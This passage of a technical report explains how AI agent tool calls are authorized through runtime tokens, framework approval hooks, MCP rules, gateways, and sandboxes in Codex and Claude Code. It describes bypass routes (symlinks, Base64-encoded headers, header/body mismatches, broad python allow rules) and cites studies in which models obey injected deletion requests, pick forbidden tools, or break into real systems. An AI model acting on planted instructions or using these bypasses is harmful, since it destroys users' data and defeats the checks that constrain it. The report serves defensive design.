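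The design also depends on where the policy comes from. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even when the operator prepares the policy in advance. This excludes policies that a model derives from the user's request. The gate could run inside the application, in a separate local process or at a central gateway, but every call with side effects has to pass through it.

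### Permission in the prompt and permission in the runtime

A developer could instead describe the permission in the prompt and tell the model to respect it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) compares this with a permission that the runtime verifies. The study first appeared in August 2026, and an October revision withdrew or narrowed several of its main claims and corrected some of the figures for this comparison.

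In the study, an agent manages files and an attacker can place instructions in its stored memory. The permission is a signed token that specifies what the agent may do and when it expires. One mechanism puts the token in the system prompt and tells the model that high-risk calls require it. In the other, the software that runs the tools checks for a valid token before each high-risk call, regardless of what the model has written.

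The prompt gave little protection when a trusted component had unknowingly signed a memory record containing the attacker's instruction. Four OpenAI models attempted the requested action in 62 to 100 percent of trials. The runtime check covered only actions listed as needing a token. It stopped every attempt by GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-nano, but the action requested of GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano wasn't on the list and reached the tool in 38 and 100 percent of trials, respectively.

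A larger test in October ran GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on real files in a sandbox. The runtime hid the tokens from the models and compared each token's scope with the path in the model's call. The models tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folder, and none of the attempts succeeded. Leong points out that such checks are deterministic, so the result confirms that the code works but doesn't measure its resistance to an attacker who adapts.

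Of those 83 attempts, 34 used a symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects to another location. The link was inside the permitted folder but pointed outside it. A check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34. The tested check first resolved the link to its real destination and denied them all.

The same problem could affect the cleanup task. If `/shared/reports/archive` is a link to `/shared/contracts`, a policy that permits everything under `/shared/reports` could allow an agent to delete the contracts. For agents that work directly on a computer's files, LangChain's Deep Agents checks both the requested path and the link's destination against its access rules.

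Neither kind of token helps when the harmful action is within the permitted scope. In 42 trials, the attacker used text to request a deletion inside the folder that the token covered, and the deletion went ahead in 31.

### The approval hooks that frameworks offer

LangChain and OpenAI both provide ways to stop a call before it runs. The developer has to switch them on.

LangChain's *Custom middleware* describes the most general one, `wrap_tool_call`. It places the developer's own function around every tool call, and that function decides whether the tool runs at all. Connecting the `decide` function above takes only a few lines:

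```python
@wrap_tool_call
def authorize(request, handler):
    verdict = decide(request.tool_call, context, policy)
    if verdict != "allow":
        return ToolMessage(
            content=verdict,
            tool_call_id=request.tool_call["id"],
        )
    return handler(request)
```

If the verdict is "deny", the code never calls `handler`, so the tool doesn't run and the model receives the reason.

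For decisions that need a person, LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes ready-made middleware that pauses the agent and saves its state. The developer lists the tools that need review. The reviewer can then approve the call, edit its arguments, reject it, or answer in place of the tool. A further option, `when`, limits the pauses to calls with certain arguments. For the payment agent, the setup could be:

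```python
HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(
    interrupt_on={
        "update_payout_account": {
            "allowed_decisions": ["approve", "reject"],
            "when": lambda request:
                request.tool_call["args"]["account"] not in VERIFIED,
        },
    }
)
```

The middleware pauses only for tools on the list. If the developer later adds a tool called `close_account` and forgets to list it, the agent can call it without review. ScopeGate would deny the new tool until somebody wrote a rule for it.

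With the `when` option, a tool can run even after the reviewer has rejected the call. LangChain evaluates the condition again after the reviewer answers, and if the condition is no longer true, LangChain ignores the answer and runs the tool. Suppose `delete_files` needs review only when the folder holds more than 30 files. The agent proposes to delete the old reports, and the call pauses because the folder holds 40 files. While the reviewer is deciding, a colleague moves 15 of them elsewhere. The reviewer rejects the deletion, but the folder now holds only 25 files, so the deletion goes ahead.

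LangChain warns developers that the condition must give the same result both times. The payout account condition is safe because it depends only on the call's arguments and a fixed list, but a condition that depends on the clock, the contents of a folder or an account balance could give a different result the second time.

Another documented problem can make a tool run twice. In the mode that LangChain recommends for new agents, each call pauses separately for review. If the reviewer's application sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the valid answers can run while their requests still appear to be waiting. If the reviewer answers those requests again, the tools run again. For a refund, an idempotency key that the payment service recognizes would prevent a second payment, but ordinary tools have no such protection.

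OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes similar hooks in the company's framework, the Agents SDK. A developer can mark a tool with `needsApproval`, which makes the run stop and return a list of pending calls. The application approves or rejects each one and then resumes the run. The sample code prints the name of each pending call and approves it automatically, so a developer who copies the sample has to replace the automatic approval with a real decision.

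The SDK also has automatic checks called guardrails. An input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the shop's main agent passes a refund to a second agent, neither guardrail necessarily examines the refund call. OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the effect. A tool guardrail does this by checking the arguments of the function it is attached to.

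OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automatic reviewer for risky actions, but applications built with the Agents SDK don't inherit it. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends that developers build an equivalent that compares each call's target and arguments with the approved scope and refuses the action if the review times out. These are the main elements of fail-closed per-call authorization.

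### The case for leaving policy to the developer

LangChain's Deep Agents follows a "trust the LLM" model, in which the agent can do anything its tools allow and the developer is responsible for setting limits in the tools or the sandbox. In its *Security policy*, LangChain tells developers to assume that an agent may use its credentials in any way their permissions allow. If a database login can delete data, they should expect the model to delete data at some point. LangChain also advises them to confine an agent with file access to one directory and to consider running it in a container.

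The rules for reporting vulnerabilities follow the same division. LangChain doesn't count prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it exploits a separate flaw in the framework's code. When a developer's code runs as designed, LangChain treats that as expected behavior. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (February 2026) also excludes problems that affect only LangChain's users and involve no flaw under LangChain's control. Under these rules, the payout attack would be a problem in the shop's application.

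This position makes practical sense because the people who build a framework can't know which accounts a shop has verified, how large a refund its staff may give, or which folders a team considers disposable. The same call can be routine at one company and fraudulent at another, so any limits LangChain set for everyone would be too strict for some developers and too loose for others. Limits in the credentials also apply to code that bypasses the framework, which a check inside the framework wouldn't catch.

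The counterargument is that many developers will use the framework's defaults. Someone who follows a short tutorial and gets a working payment agent has no obvious reason to look for `wrap_tool_call`. LangChain itself recognizes that defaults matter, since its rules prioritize flaws in "default behavior and the configurations developers commonly use". Nobody in this debate seems to have measured how many deployed agents have a per-call check, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

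Other companies have started to offer the missing check as an add-on. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* introduces an open-source toolkit that checks each tool call against a policy before it runs, because MCP has no built-in point for doing so. But like an optional hook, an add-on protects only the developers who already know they need it.

For practical reasons, a framework can't write the policy, but that doesn't justify running a tool that has none. The framework could require every tool to have either a rule for its arguments or an explicit setting that permits any value, and refuse to start the agent otherwise. Some developers would choose the permissive setting to save time, but a colleague or an auditor could find that line in their code before the agent changed a payout account.

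## What tool protocols specify and what they leave to others

A check in the agent framework covers only the host's side of a call. Many tools run on a server that another company wrote, and the host's developer usually can't see what that server checks. A protocol can specify which side must do what. MCP does this for some duties, such as validating arguments, but it leaves the decision whether to ask the user almost entirely to the host.

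The July 2026 revision of MCP is still current. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules the next revision for 30 March 2027.

### One call from list to result

MCP's rules apply to clients and servers. A client is the part of the host that exchanges messages with a tool server. In the cleanup task, a call goes through four steps:

| Step | What happens | Who can refuse |
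|---|---|---|
| `tools/list` | The server sends the client its tools, with their descriptions and schemas | The server can leave out tools that the caller's credential doesn't cover, and the host can remove more before the model receives the list |
| Selection | The model proposes a call to `delete_files` | The model can decline, and the host can discard the proposal or ask the user |
| `tools/call` | The client sends the tool name and arguments | A gateway on the network can block the message, and the server can reject the arguments, deny access or ask a question first |
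| Result | The server reports what it did | The host can keep the report from the model, but it can't bring the files back |

The server has to check the caller's access at `tools/call` even if it has already filtered the tool list. A client may reuse the list for as long as the server permits, which is five minutes in the Model Context Protocol's example. If an administrator withdraws permission for a tool during that time, the model can still propose it.

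Stopping a call that has already started is less reliable. Over HTTP, the client cancels by closing the response stream. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server should then stop as soon as is practical, but it may already have deleted some of the 31 files. If the connection breaks by accident, the client has to send the call again as a new request, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, even though the first request may already have taken effect. Deleting old reports twice does little harm, but a payment could go through twice.

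### What MUST and SHOULD require

Internet standards give these capitalized words fixed meanings. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and software that breaks it doesn't conform to the standard. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY marks something optional.

For tool calls, Model Context Protocol divides the duties like this:

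| Servers MUST | Clients SHOULD |
|---|---|
| Validate all tool inputs | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations |
| Implement access controls | Show the user the inputs before sending them |
| Limit the rate of calls | Check results before the model receives them |
| Sanitize tool outputs | Set timeouts and log tool use |

A person SHOULD also always be able to deny a tool call. But the protocol doesn't mandate how users interact with tools, so each host's developer decides what that person sees and when.

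A server that accepts any folder path without checking it breaks the specification. Asking someone before the agent deletes files is only recommended, so a host that lets it delete 31 files without asking may still conform if its developer had a good reason. If that deletion was wrong, the user could show only that the host disregarded a recommendation.

In its overview of the previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025) used stronger wording, saying that hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. However, that "must" is lowercase, and only the capitalized "MUST" has the formal meaning. A server also couldn't verify the consent, because an ordinary `tools/call` message has no field for it.

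This division poorly matches the information each side has. The server must control access without having the user's request, while the host has the request but isn't strictly required to check the deletion against it. An unwanted deletion can therefore happen even when both programs conform to the specification.

Some of the server's duties are also hard to test. Unlike checking an argument against a schema, the duty to "sanitize tool outputs" has no clear result, because an instruction planted in a report is ordinary text, and a server that removed suspicious sentences would be altering the user's documents.

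MCP also leaves a gap in access control, because it recommends its authorization framework for servers reached over HTTP but does not require it. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) says that a local server that the host starts on the same machine should instead take its credentials from its environment. The server may then have as much access as the user's own account.

There is a reasonable case for using a weaker word than MUST for confirmation, since an agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask and would violate the requirement. A March 2026 Model Context Protocol post describes a split among the protocol's users. Developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more information about each tool so they can write policies.

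A stricter rule could still accommodate both groups. A draft Model Context Protocol (MCP) extension on file transfers has the host get the user's approval before it sends a file, or apply the agent's policy if no user is present. If MCP required the same for destructive tools, every deletion would need either an approval or a policy set beforehand, and agents could still run overnight.

### Tool annotations

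A server can attach annotations to a tool to describe its behavior. Four of them help a host judge the risk of a call:

| Annotation | What it indicates | Default | What a host might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, as well as add | True | Show a warning if true |
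| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or content | True | Treat the output as untrusted if true |

The defaults treat a tool without annotations as able to change things, destroy data and bring in outside content, and as unsafe to repeat. A "destructive" change may still be reversible, since a deleted file may be in a recycle bin. Many servers offer tools without annotations, and Model Context Protocol reports that hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

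Annotations come from the server's developer, so a malicious server can mark `delete_files` as read-only and delete the files anyway. Clients therefore MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The server's name is no basis for that trust, because servers report their own names and the protocol doesn't verify them. Model Context Protocol advises against using these names for security decisions.

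The rule came out of a dispute over the original proposal in 2025. Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create MCP, accepted that the information would be useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. As a compromise, the specification calls all annotations hints, requires clients to distrust them by default, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

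Ignoring hints from an untrusted server is relatively safe because the client then falls back on the pessimistic defaults. A false `readOnlyHint` gains the attacker nothing if the host asks for confirmation regardless. The danger arises when a host relies on a hint that makes a tool look safe.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a destructive call to an MCP tool that advertises a destructive annotation, even if the tool also advertises a read-only hint. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the manual for the C# library, says clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. Taken literally, this would also stop Codex from requiring approval because of an untrusted server's destructive annotation. But if that annotation is false, the user only loses a few seconds to an unnecessary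 approval request, whereas a false read-only hint could suppress a necessary request and lead to lost files.

OpenAI's rule depends on the server advertising the annotation, and a dishonest server would leave it out. To cover that case, a host has to apply MCP's default and treat the missing annotation as true.

### Hints and contracts

The Model Context Protocol distinguishes a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which a component of the system enforces. A safeguard that works only when an annotation is true needs a contract, which belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

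Suppose a team wants an agent to read a shared folder without changing it. Setting `readOnlyHint` to true on the server's tools only states the server developer's claim that they don't modify anything. If the server's storage credential permits only reading, the storage system will refuse a deletion regardless of the annotations.

Annotations also describe one tool at a time, while the risk often comes from combining tools. The developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. An attacker can plant instructions in the content that make the agent send out the private data. Whether an email search tool is dangerous can therefore depend on which other tools the user has connected in that session.

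The March post lists five proposals for richer annotations, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on the trustworthiness and sensitivity of data. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, adopted in April, set up a group to consider the proposals together, with four drafts on its first agenda. The group can only recommend changes, and the July revision added no new annotations. If the March 2027 release follows MCP's regular timetable, a proposal would have to be final by about mid-January to be included.

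One of the four drafts concerns preflight checks, and the group is also considering whether to let annotations change between calls. Currently, a tool that does several things, such as a `manage_files` tool that can both list and delete files, has to carry one fixed label, so a cautious host would ask for confirmation each time the agent lists a folder. A label that depended on the arguments could limit confirmation to deletions, though it would still be a hint.

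### Questions from the tool server

MCP lets a server send its own question to the user through the host, a feature called elicitation, so the server doesn't have to rely on the host to request confirmation.

Before July 2026, a server did this by opening its own request to the client. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), it instead returns the question as the result of the call. For the cleanup task, that result could be:

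```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Delete 31 files from /shared/reports?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {"confirmed": {"type": "boolean"}},
          "required": ["confirmed"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
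  "requestState": "(protected data for the server)"
}
```

The server hasn't deleted anything yet. The host shows the question to the user, then sends the original call again with the answer and an exact copy of `requestState`. The server deletes the files when it receives the second call.

The server can supply the number 31, which the host couldn't have worked out from a folder name and a date. A server can now ask a question only in reply to a call, so it can no longer interrupt the user at arbitrary times. Model Context Protocol notes that every prompt therefore traces back to something the user or the agent started.

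Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* defines three responses: accept, decline and cancel. Cancel covers a user who closes the window without choosing. If a form asks the user to confirm deleting files and the user submits it with "no" selected, the response is still "accept", but with `confirmed` set to false. The server therefore has to check `confirmed` as well, because if it checked only for "accept" it would delete the files.

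The client MUST show which server is asking and let the user decline. But the answer reaches the server through the host, and a faulty host could fill in "accept" without showing anyone the question. Elicitation's second mode avoids this by sending the user to a web page, where the answer goes directly to the server. Servers MUST use that mode for passwords and payment credentials. It would also suit confirming a large payment, since the server wouldn't have to rely on the host to relay the answer correctly.

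Someone could also change the call between the question and the answer. Suppose the user approves the deletion of 31 reports, but the second call arrives with the folder changed to `/shared/contracts`. To catch this, the server can store a digest of the original arguments in `requestState` and check the new arguments against it. The Model Context Protocol recommends doing this and recording the user's identity and a short expiry time. If the state affects authorization, the server MUST also protect it against tampering, for example with a cryptographic signature.

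An example published with the Model Context Protocol release candidate in May shows why the protection matters. The user sees the question "Delete 3 files?", and `requestState` decodes to a plain list of three file names, so a client could edit the list after the user approves it. The final specification's main example uses a protected value in that field.

Even a protected state may be valid more than once, so a server that has to prevent reuse, for example to avoid issuing the same refund twice, must keep its own record of the states it has accepted.

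Some hosts don't support elicitation, and a server MUST NOT send questions to a client that hasn't declared support. The protocol allows the server's developer to require confirmation or make it optional. If it's required, a server that can't ask returns an error and leaves the files in place. If it's optional, the server can delete them without asking.

The database company Supabase plans to use the feature this way. In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase describes tools that would ask the user to confirm before running a query that deletes data. Such questions were difficult under the old method because Supabase's server keeps no state between requests.

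### Headers that a gateway can read

Companies often route network traffic through a gateway that applies their own rules. Under earlier versions of MCP, a gateway had to parse the JSON body of each message to find out which tool it called. The July revision requires clients to copy the method and the tool name into HTTP headers. A server can also mark individual arguments for copying. If it marks `folder`, the deletion arrives with these headers, along with one for the protocol version:

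```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: delete_files
Mcp-Param-Folder: /shared/reports
```

A gateway can now allow `delete_files` for `/shared/reports` and block it for every other folder. The gateway authorizes each call outside both the host and the tool server, so a company can use it with an agent whose framework has no such check.

A gateway can reliably enforce policy on message headers only if the headers match the body. Otherwise, a manipulated client could write `list_files` in the header to get past the gateway and `delete_files` in the body for the server to run. Model Context Protocol requires servers to reject such a mismatch. Older versions of the protocol have no such rule, so it advises gateways that rely on these headers to reject messages from those versions.

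Encoding creates another way around a careless rule. Names with unusual characters travel in Base64, a way of writing any data in plain characters, and the server decodes them before comparing. A client could encode an ordinary name too:

```http
Mcp-Name: =?base64?ZGVsZXRlX2ZpbGVz?=
```

An encoded header value can also mean `delete_files`. A gateway that blocks the literal text "delete_files" would let the encoded name through unless it decoded the header first, as the specification requires. A gateway that allows only listed names would fail safely, because it would reject the encoded text as unlisted.

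Many arguments never reach the headers. The server's developer chooses which ones to copy, and only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values qualify. A list of file paths can't be copied, and neither can a refund amount that the tool's schema declares as a decimal number. When the model leaves out an argument, the client omits its header too. A `delete_files` call without a date would delete all 40 reports, so a gateway rule for that tool should deny any call that lacks the date header.

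Local servers that communicate through a process's standard input and output have no HTTP headers at all, so a network gateway can't control them.

### Handles

MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to connect one call to the next returns an identifier, called a handle, which the model passes back as an argument. For example, a file server could offer a `prepare_deletion` tool that selects the 31 old reports and returns the handle `batch_17`, and a second tool that takes the handle and deletes the batch.

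The model can read and copy a handle, and so can anyone who reads the conversation or the logs. The Model Context Protocol therefore advises servers that authenticate their callers to treat a handle as "a name, not a capability". If a handle such as `batch_17` identifies a batch, the server should check on every call whether the caller may use that batch, so that knowing the handle isn't enough to gain access. In Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, by contrast, the reference itself carries the permission.

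That check compares the handle with the caller's permissions, so it doesn't stop every planted instruction. If the employee's account can also delete `batch_18`, which contains the contracts, text in an uploaded file could lead the model to send that handle instead. The call would pass the check because the account has permission to delete that batch.

A server without authentication can't check who is calling, so anyone with the handle can use it. The advice for such servers is to make the handle hard to guess and have it expire.

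### Telling the model or filtering the list

A host can tell the model which tools it may use, or it can leave the other tools off the list it gives the model. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares the two methods and is the source of the figures on unauthorized tool calls in *Subjects, Not Authors*.

Uppala built a registry of 507 tools for services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and sorted them into areas such as payments and analytics. In each of 200 tasks, an agent permitted to work in one area received a request that called for a tool from another. Some requests named the forbidden operation directly, while others implied it, claimed special authority or came after a harmless one. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

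| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

*Subjects, Not Authors* labels the first set of figures as control by prompt alone, but those models received no rule to follow. The effect of filtering is the difference between the last two columns, which ranges from 4 to 37 percentage points.

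Even that difference may overstate how often a model would break the rule in normal use, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool in every task. A second experiment let them decline and included 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With the rule in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99 percent of these, compared with 35 percent for Qwen and 13 percent for Llama. Good judgment doesn't fully explain Haiku's rate, since it also handled fewer than 20 percent of the legitimate requests correctly.

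Compared with the prompt rule, filtering raised Llama's success rate on legitimate work from 77.9 to 82.1 percent but lowered Qwen's from 60.7 to 48.6 percent. The filter didn't block any permitted calls, so the changes came from how each model responded to a shorter list.

All three models are small, and two date from 2024, so the middle column is a poor guide to current flagships. The zeros don't depend on the model, because Uppala's filter runs in a proxy, a program between the client and the tool servers. The proxy removes forbidden tools from the list and checks the name again at `tools/call`. The second check is necessary because planted text can name a tool that the model was never offered. In a test on one machine, the proxy took about 1.5 milliseconds to filter a list, so the delay is not a reason to avoid it.

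The proxy relies on correct labels, so if a malicious server registers a payment tool as an analytics tool, the proxy will offer it to the analytics agent. A company that runs its own tool servers may not need a proxy, since the July revision explicitly allows a server to vary its tool list by the caller's credential.

*Subjects, Not Authors* also tested filtering with a permitted tool that returned trade documents containing protected fields. With filtering alone, the protected values reached the model in all 105 cases. When a rule removed those fields from the tool's results, none did, but the rule failed in all seven measurable cases where the value appeared elsewhere, such as in free text.

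## When the command is a program: shell access, generated code and sandboxes

A call to `delete_files` has a name and separate fields, and most of the checks described so far compare them with a list. A shell tool also has a name, such as `bash`, but its one important argument is a program. A gateway that reads only the tool name can't distinguish a program that lists a folder from one that empties it. A check can examine the program's text before it runs, or the operating system can limit what the program does while it runs.

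### What the text of a command leaves out

Suppose the user asks the agent to move last year's reports into an archive, and the model writes:

```sh
cd /shared/reports && mkdir -p archive && mv *-2025.txt archive/ && rm -r drafts
```

The framework receives one call with one string, but the shell runs four commands. The first three do what the user asked, and the last deletes a folder the user never mentioned. Checking only the first word, `cd`, would not detect the deletion.

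The text also doesn't fix the effect. The shell replaces `*-2025.txt` with the names of whatever matching files exist at that moment, so the same string could move three files today and 30 tomorrow. Other commands depend even more on the state of the machine:

| Command text | What determines its effect |
|---|---|
| `rm *.tmp` | The files in the current folder |
| `npm test` | The test script that the project defines |
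| `git commit` | Any hooks, meaning scripts that Git runs automatically, in the repository |
| `python report.py` | The contents of `report.py` |

An agent that can edit files can change what is in the right-hand column, then run a command whose text looks routine.

A third difficulty is that the checker and the shell parse the command separately. The shell expands variables and wildcards before it runs anything. If the checker doesn't reproduce those steps exactly, it may approve one command while the shell runs another.

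The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how much work a careful text check takes. Users write rules that tell Claude Code to allow, deny or ask about commands that match a pattern. Claude Code splits a compound command at operators such as `&&` and skips the permission prompt only if every part is allowed, so a rule that allows `mv` would not cover the `rm` in the example. A deny rule applies if any part matches, even inside a loop. Claude Code asks the user about any command that it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters.

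Claude Code asks for approval before running some commands because their effects depend on the machine's state. It normally treats `find` as read-only, but asks if the command contains an unquoted wildcard, because the shell could replace the wildcard with a file name that `find` reads as an option such as `-delete`. It also asks before running Git in a different directory, because Git might execute that directory's hooks.

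A general approval rule for `find` doesn't cover the earlier command that deletes reports last modified before 2026. The user has to approve that command each time or write a rule for that exact string. The exact rule matches only the command's text, not the files it deletes. If a colleague later copies ten older reports into the folder with their original dates, the same command will delete those too, without prompting the user.

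Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the rule matches the usual way of writing a command and the same program can often be started another way. As with a gateway that blocks listed tool names, a harmful command that a deny rule misses may still run, depending on the user's other rules and settings.

### Why a rule for `python` allows nearly everything

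Allowing every command with a certain prefix makes sense if the program behind it can do only a few things. But Python runs whatever code it receives, so a rule that allows every command starting with `python`, perhaps to run a test script, also lets the model delete files, upload data and launch other programs through Python code. A deny rule for `rm` wouldn't prevent the deletions, since Python has its own functions for deleting files.

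Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands as of June 2026. It adds that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent have rules for interpreters such as Python or Node. It's unclear whether those two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one of these; otherwise, about a quarter of all active users did.

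*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`, though it gives no percentage. One configuration file always allowed a command that launches another Codex agent with its sandbox and approvals switched off. OpenAI staff presumably know what an interpreter can do, so they seem more likely to have allowed these commands for convenience than out of ignorance.

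OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends narrower prefixes, such as `cargo test` or `pnpm run lint`, instead of `python` or `curl`. This helps, but `cargo test` and `pnpm run lint` still run code or scripts from the project, which the agent may have just edited. The configuration that OpenAI (2026) published for its own staff has stronger examples. It allows `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which display proposed code changes on GitHub, and three `kubectl` subcommands that inspect a cluster of servers. With these commands, the agent chooses what to look at but doesn't supply the code that runs.

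A product can also ignore the broad rules. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions, and these rules would let the most dangerous commands skip that review. Anthropic therefore drops rules for interpreters, unrestricted shell access and package managers' run commands, but acknowledges that any such list will be incomplete.

### Limits below the text

To open a file, delete it or connect to a network, a program in any language must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. By then, the shell has expanded its wildcards and Python has computed the path of the file to delete, so the kernel receives a specific operation on a specific path. A sandbox that restricts system calls doesn't need to interpret the original command.

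OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes how Codex applies such limits to the commands it starts. Tools such as Git, package managers and test runners inherit them. The mechanism differs by system, as Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, explains:

| System | Mechanism | How it limits a command |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Seatbelt | Codex writes a profile of permitted operations and starts the command under it |
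| Linux | bubblewrap and seccomp | bubblewrap restricts the command's view of the file system, and seccomp filters its system calls |
| Windows | Restricted tokens, access control lists and firewall rules | The command runs with reduced privileges and can write only where the lists permit |

Suppose the cleanup agent runs on Linux with `/shared/reports` as its workspace. A command then starts in three steps:

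1. Codex starts bubblewrap, which gives the command a view of the file system where the workspace is writable and other locations, apart from temporary folders, are read-only.
2. Inside that view, a helper program sets a flag that prevents the command from gaining new privileges, then installs the seccomp filter. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model*, describes this as the inner stage.
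3. The command runs. If it tries to delete `/shared/contracts`, the kernel refuses, whether the attempt comes from `rm`, a Python script or a program that the model wrote a minute earlier.

OpenAI designed its own sandbox for Codex on Windows after rejecting the existing options. One option was to mark the workspace as "low integrity", a Windows label for things that deserve little trust. OpenAI rejected it because every low-integrity process on the computer, not just Codex, could then have written to the developer's files.

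A sandbox also has to start before it can protect anything. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) lists sandboxes that fail closed on Linux and Windows among the August 2026 changes to Codex. Claude Code has weaker defaults. According to Anthropic, its sandbox is off until someone turns it on, and commands run without it if a required component is missing, although an administrator can make Claude Code exit instead. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

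Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The file tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. The sandbox would block a shell command that tried to delete the contracts, but a local MCP server with a `delete_files` tool could still delete them. One remedy is to run the MCP server in a sandbox too. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) gives this as an example use of the `codex sandbox` command.

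### Files, network and secrets in Codex

By default, Codex can write to the current directory and to temporary directories. Users can add other writable folders, called writable roots. OpenAI recommends keeping these additions narrow, but the configuration for its own staff adds all of `~/development`. If a developer keeps every project there, an agent working on one can change all the others.

Some paths stay read-only even inside a writable root. In Codex these are `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`, which can hold settings or scripts that other programs later read or run. If a sandboxed command could add a Git hook, for example, the hook would run with the developer's full permissions at the developer's next commit. Claude Code protects a longer list of paths for a similar reason, since a command that could edit the agent's settings could grant itself more permissions. The protection also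 prevents an ordinary `git commit` from finishing inside Codex's sandbox, because committing writes to `.git`.

These protected paths can't include every file that somebody might run later. An agent could put a harmful line in an ordinary build script, and it would do damage when a developer ran the script outside the sandbox.

Commands have no network access by default. When a user turns it on, Codex gives commands unrestricted access unless the user also enables a proxy, which applies rules to each destination. Suppose the cleanup agent has to send a list of deleted files to one outside service. The configuration could be:

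```toml
sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"
approval_policy = "on-request"

[sandbox_workspace_write]
writable_roots = ["/shared/reports"]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "audit.example.com" = "allow" }
```

With these settings, a command can reach `audit.example.com` and no other outside host. Without the `domains` line, it could reach none. A rule that denies a domain always overrides one that allows it.

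Codex also blocks addresses on the same computer or a private network, even if a permitted host name leads to one, because services there often trust local requests. If the name lookup fails, Codex refuses the connection. DNS rebinding could still get past this check by making a name point to a public address during the check and a private one a moment later. OpenAI advises people who face that threat to add controls at a lower network layer.

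Domain rules control where data goes, but not what it contains. Anthropic warns that permitting a broad domain such as `github.com` can give code a way to send private data out. Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks traffic by host name and, by default, doesn't decrypt it.

File limits and network limits also depend on each other. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials. A command could send out the user's SSH keys if there were no network limit, and without a file limit it could change system files and later gain network access.

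The cloud version of Codex first runs a setup phase, which can use the network and secrets to install whatever the project needs. It then deletes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline by default. Planted text therefore can't make the agent leak those secrets, but the agent can't use them either, so this arrangement suits editing and testing code better than work on a live service.

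Claude Code also offers masking for commands that need a credential. The command receives a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key in requests to approved hosts. This protects the key from theft, but the command can still do anything the key permits at those hosts.

A model's belief about its surroundings offers no comparable protection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation but broke into real systems because of a misconfigured internet connection.

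### What code can do and when it must ask

In Codex, the sandbox mode controls what a command can do, and the approval policy controls when the agent has to ask for approval.

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | `on-request` | Codex reads files and asks before it edits, runs commands or uses the network |
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | Codex works inside the workspace and asks before going beyond it |
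| `workspace-write` | `never` | Codex works inside the workspace and can't ask to go beyond it |
| `danger-full-access` | `never` | Codex has no sandbox and asks nothing |

The policy name `never` can mislead. With `workspace-write`, it means that Codex never requests more access, so a command to delete the contracts fails. A team could reasonably leave an agent running overnight with these settings. With `danger-full-access`, the same policy lets the command delete the contracts without notifying anyone.

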